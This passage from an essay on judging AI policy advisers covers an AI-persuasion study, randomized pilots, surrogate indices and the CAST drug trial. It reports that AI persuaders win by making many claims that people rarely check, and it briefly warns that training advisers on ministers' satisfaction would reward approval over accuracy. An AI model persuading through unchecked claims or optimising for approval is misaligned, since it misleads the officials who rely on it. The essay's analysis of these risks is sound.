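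Proponents cite AI systems' skill at hard-to-verify aspects of programming, such as writing code that other people can maintain, although programmers find out within months whether they can maintain a piece of code. A better argument is that human strategists have not passed these tests either, and most prominent ones would refuse to take them. It would be unfair to reject an AI adviser for lacking evidence that nobody demands from a management consultant. However, one widely used AI system could give the same bad advice to fifty governments, while a consultant's mistakes affect a few clients.

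Proponents also want each system to predict how well its judgments will hold up against those of better systems in 10 to 40 years. Such predictions would encourage modesty, but nobody could score the first ones for a decade.

### Advice that convinces

When people can't see the results of advice, they tend to judge it by how convincing it sounds. In an interview, Kahneman said that people's confidence comes mainly from the quality and coherence of the story they can construct, not from its validity. General AI systems are now very good at constructing coherent stories.

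The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

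The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. They held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept about the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

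| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was not statistically significant.

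The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

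People were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

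Most of the change in opinion did not last. Among people the researchers contacted again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. The participants also didn't know their persuaders and had little at stake. A minister with expert staff may be harder to convince.

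The fading of persuasion is less reassuring for policy advice, because a minister who is convinced for one afternoon can sign a decision that lasts for decades. Suppose that half of all recommendations are good, and that ministers accept 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Two thirds of the advice they accept is then good. If a more persuasive adviser raises those rates to 95% and 90%, only 51% of the accepted advice is good, barely better than choosing at random, although the ministers feel convinced more often.

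Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI systems that persuade by giving information could improve decisions if the information is accurate. Some of the AI models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. Whether a particular adviser leaves ministers better informed therefore depends on somebody checking its claims, and 12 claims are easier to check than 37. A government could limit an AI adviser to one page and have officials verify each statement before the minister reads it. The experiments suggest that this would make the adviser less persuasive, but they did not test whether it would lead to better decisions.

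Developers could make the problem worse by training AI advisers on how satisfied ministers are with their advice. This would be an example of Christiano's concern about easily measured goals.

### Randomized pilots

A government can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a policy by trying it on some people and not on others. In the voucher example, it could choose 4,000 small firms, give vouchers to a random half and compare the two groups a year later. Because the split is random, recessions and general enthusiasm for AI should affect both groups about equally. If 30% of firms would use AI without a voucher, the pilot needs about 1,370 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%.

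A department could also use pilots to score the AI system that advises it. If the department ran ten pilots a year and asked the system to predict each result beforehand, after three years it would have 30 blind predictions about the effects of policies. Such predictions are much closer to strategic advice than forecasts of oil prices are.

But a national policy can have different effects from a pilot. Giving vouchers to 2,000 firms hardly changes the price of training, but if every firm receives one, training companies may raise their prices and keep much of the money. Firms with vouchers may also win customers from firms without them, which would look like growth in the pilot but add nothing to the economy. A one-year pilot also doesn't measure productivity ten years later.

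### Estimating late effects from early ones

Researchers can try to fill that gap with a surrogate index, a method that the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed. It combines several early measurements into a prediction of the later result. The researchers first take older records that contain both, and use them to calculate

h(s) = the average later result among cases whose early measurements were s.

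They then apply h to the early measurements from the new experiment:

estimated late effect = average of h in the treated group − average of h in the comparison group.

Nobody has ten-year records of firms that adopted today's AI, so the government might use records of firms that adopted cloud software. Suppose they show that a firm's growth in output per worker over ten years averaged

5 + 4u + 0.5g per cent,

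where u is 1 if the firm was using the technology after a year and 0 if it was not, and g is its percentage growth in output per worker in the first year. In the pilot, 40% of firms with vouchers use AI after a year, and their output per worker has grown by 2% on average. For the other firms, the figures are 30% and 1.6%. The index is 5 + 1.6 + 1 = 7.6 for the first group and 5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 7.0 for the second. The vouchers should therefore add about 0.6 percentage points of growth over ten years.

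This estimate is right only if the early measurements capture everything through which the vouchers affect later results. For example, firms with vouchers might stop training junior staff because AI can do their work, then run short of experienced people in year six, and neither u nor g would show this. The relationship between early and late results seen with cloud software must also hold for AI. Firms that adopted cloud software without a subsidy may have been better managed than firms that adopt AI because of a voucher, in which case the index would overestimate the vouchers' benefits.

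The method can work well. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training programme in California and found that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. They could confirm this only because they already had the full nine years of results.

### The CAST trial

The standard warning about surrogate outcomes comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, hoping to save lives.

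The researchers first gave the drugs to heart-attack survivors and admitted to the main comparison only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. They then randomly assigned patients to continue treatment or take a placebo. The surrogate outcome therefore looked good for every patient in the comparison. These are the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

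| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, causing roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped giving them in 1989. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats as intended, but they could also trigger fatal heart rhythms. A surrogate index based on irregular beats would have missed this second effect and predicted fewer deaths.

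Doctors had not noticed the harm in ordinary practice. When a patient died after a heart attack, the heart attack was an obvious explanation, and nobody could tell whether the patient would have lived without the drug. An AI adviser trained on doctors' notes and textbooks from the time would probably have recommended the drugs and given convincing reasons.

CAST could correct the mistake because deaths came within months and the trial had a placebo group. If the extra deaths had come twenty years later, doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs until then.

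### Reversible steps and their limits

If a pilot is impossible, a government can still adopt a policy for a limited time and set a review date. It should write down in advance what would count as failure. For example, the law might end the voucher scheme after three years unless an outside body finds that it raised adoption by at least five percentage points. Without such a rule, supporters can choose a favourable measure after seeing the results.

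Klein's premortem can help choose what to measure. Before a project starts, everyone involved imagines that it has failed and takes two minutes to write down why. If someone writes that training companies kept the money, the government knows to record prices from the beginning. Kahneman thinks a premortem rarely leads people to abandon a plan they are about to adopt, but usually improves the plan.

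A review still has to estimate what would have happened without the policy, and early reviews favour policies whose benefits come first. A school reform that disrupts lessons for two years and then helps pupils for twenty would fail a review in its second year. Some steps are also harder to reverse than they look. A government can stop issuing vouchers, but it can't give people back the jobs they lost while the scheme ran.

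Some strategic choices cannot be tested on a small scale first or fully reversed later. A country cannot run a randomized trial of nuclear deterrence, or learn how a war would go by first fighting it in one province. It can leave a currency union, but by then people will have signed contracts in the shared currency and moved their savings into it. If a company publishes the weights of a powerful AI model, other people can keep copies even if the company later withdraws it. Genetically modified insects released into the wild can likewise keep breeding after their developers change their minds.

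Delay helps with some of these choices. Researchers can study the insect in cages for ten years before anyone releases it, and a company can let outsiders test a model before publishing it. A government with four days to answer an ultimatum has no time for such tests, and it will never find out what would have happened if it had answered differently.
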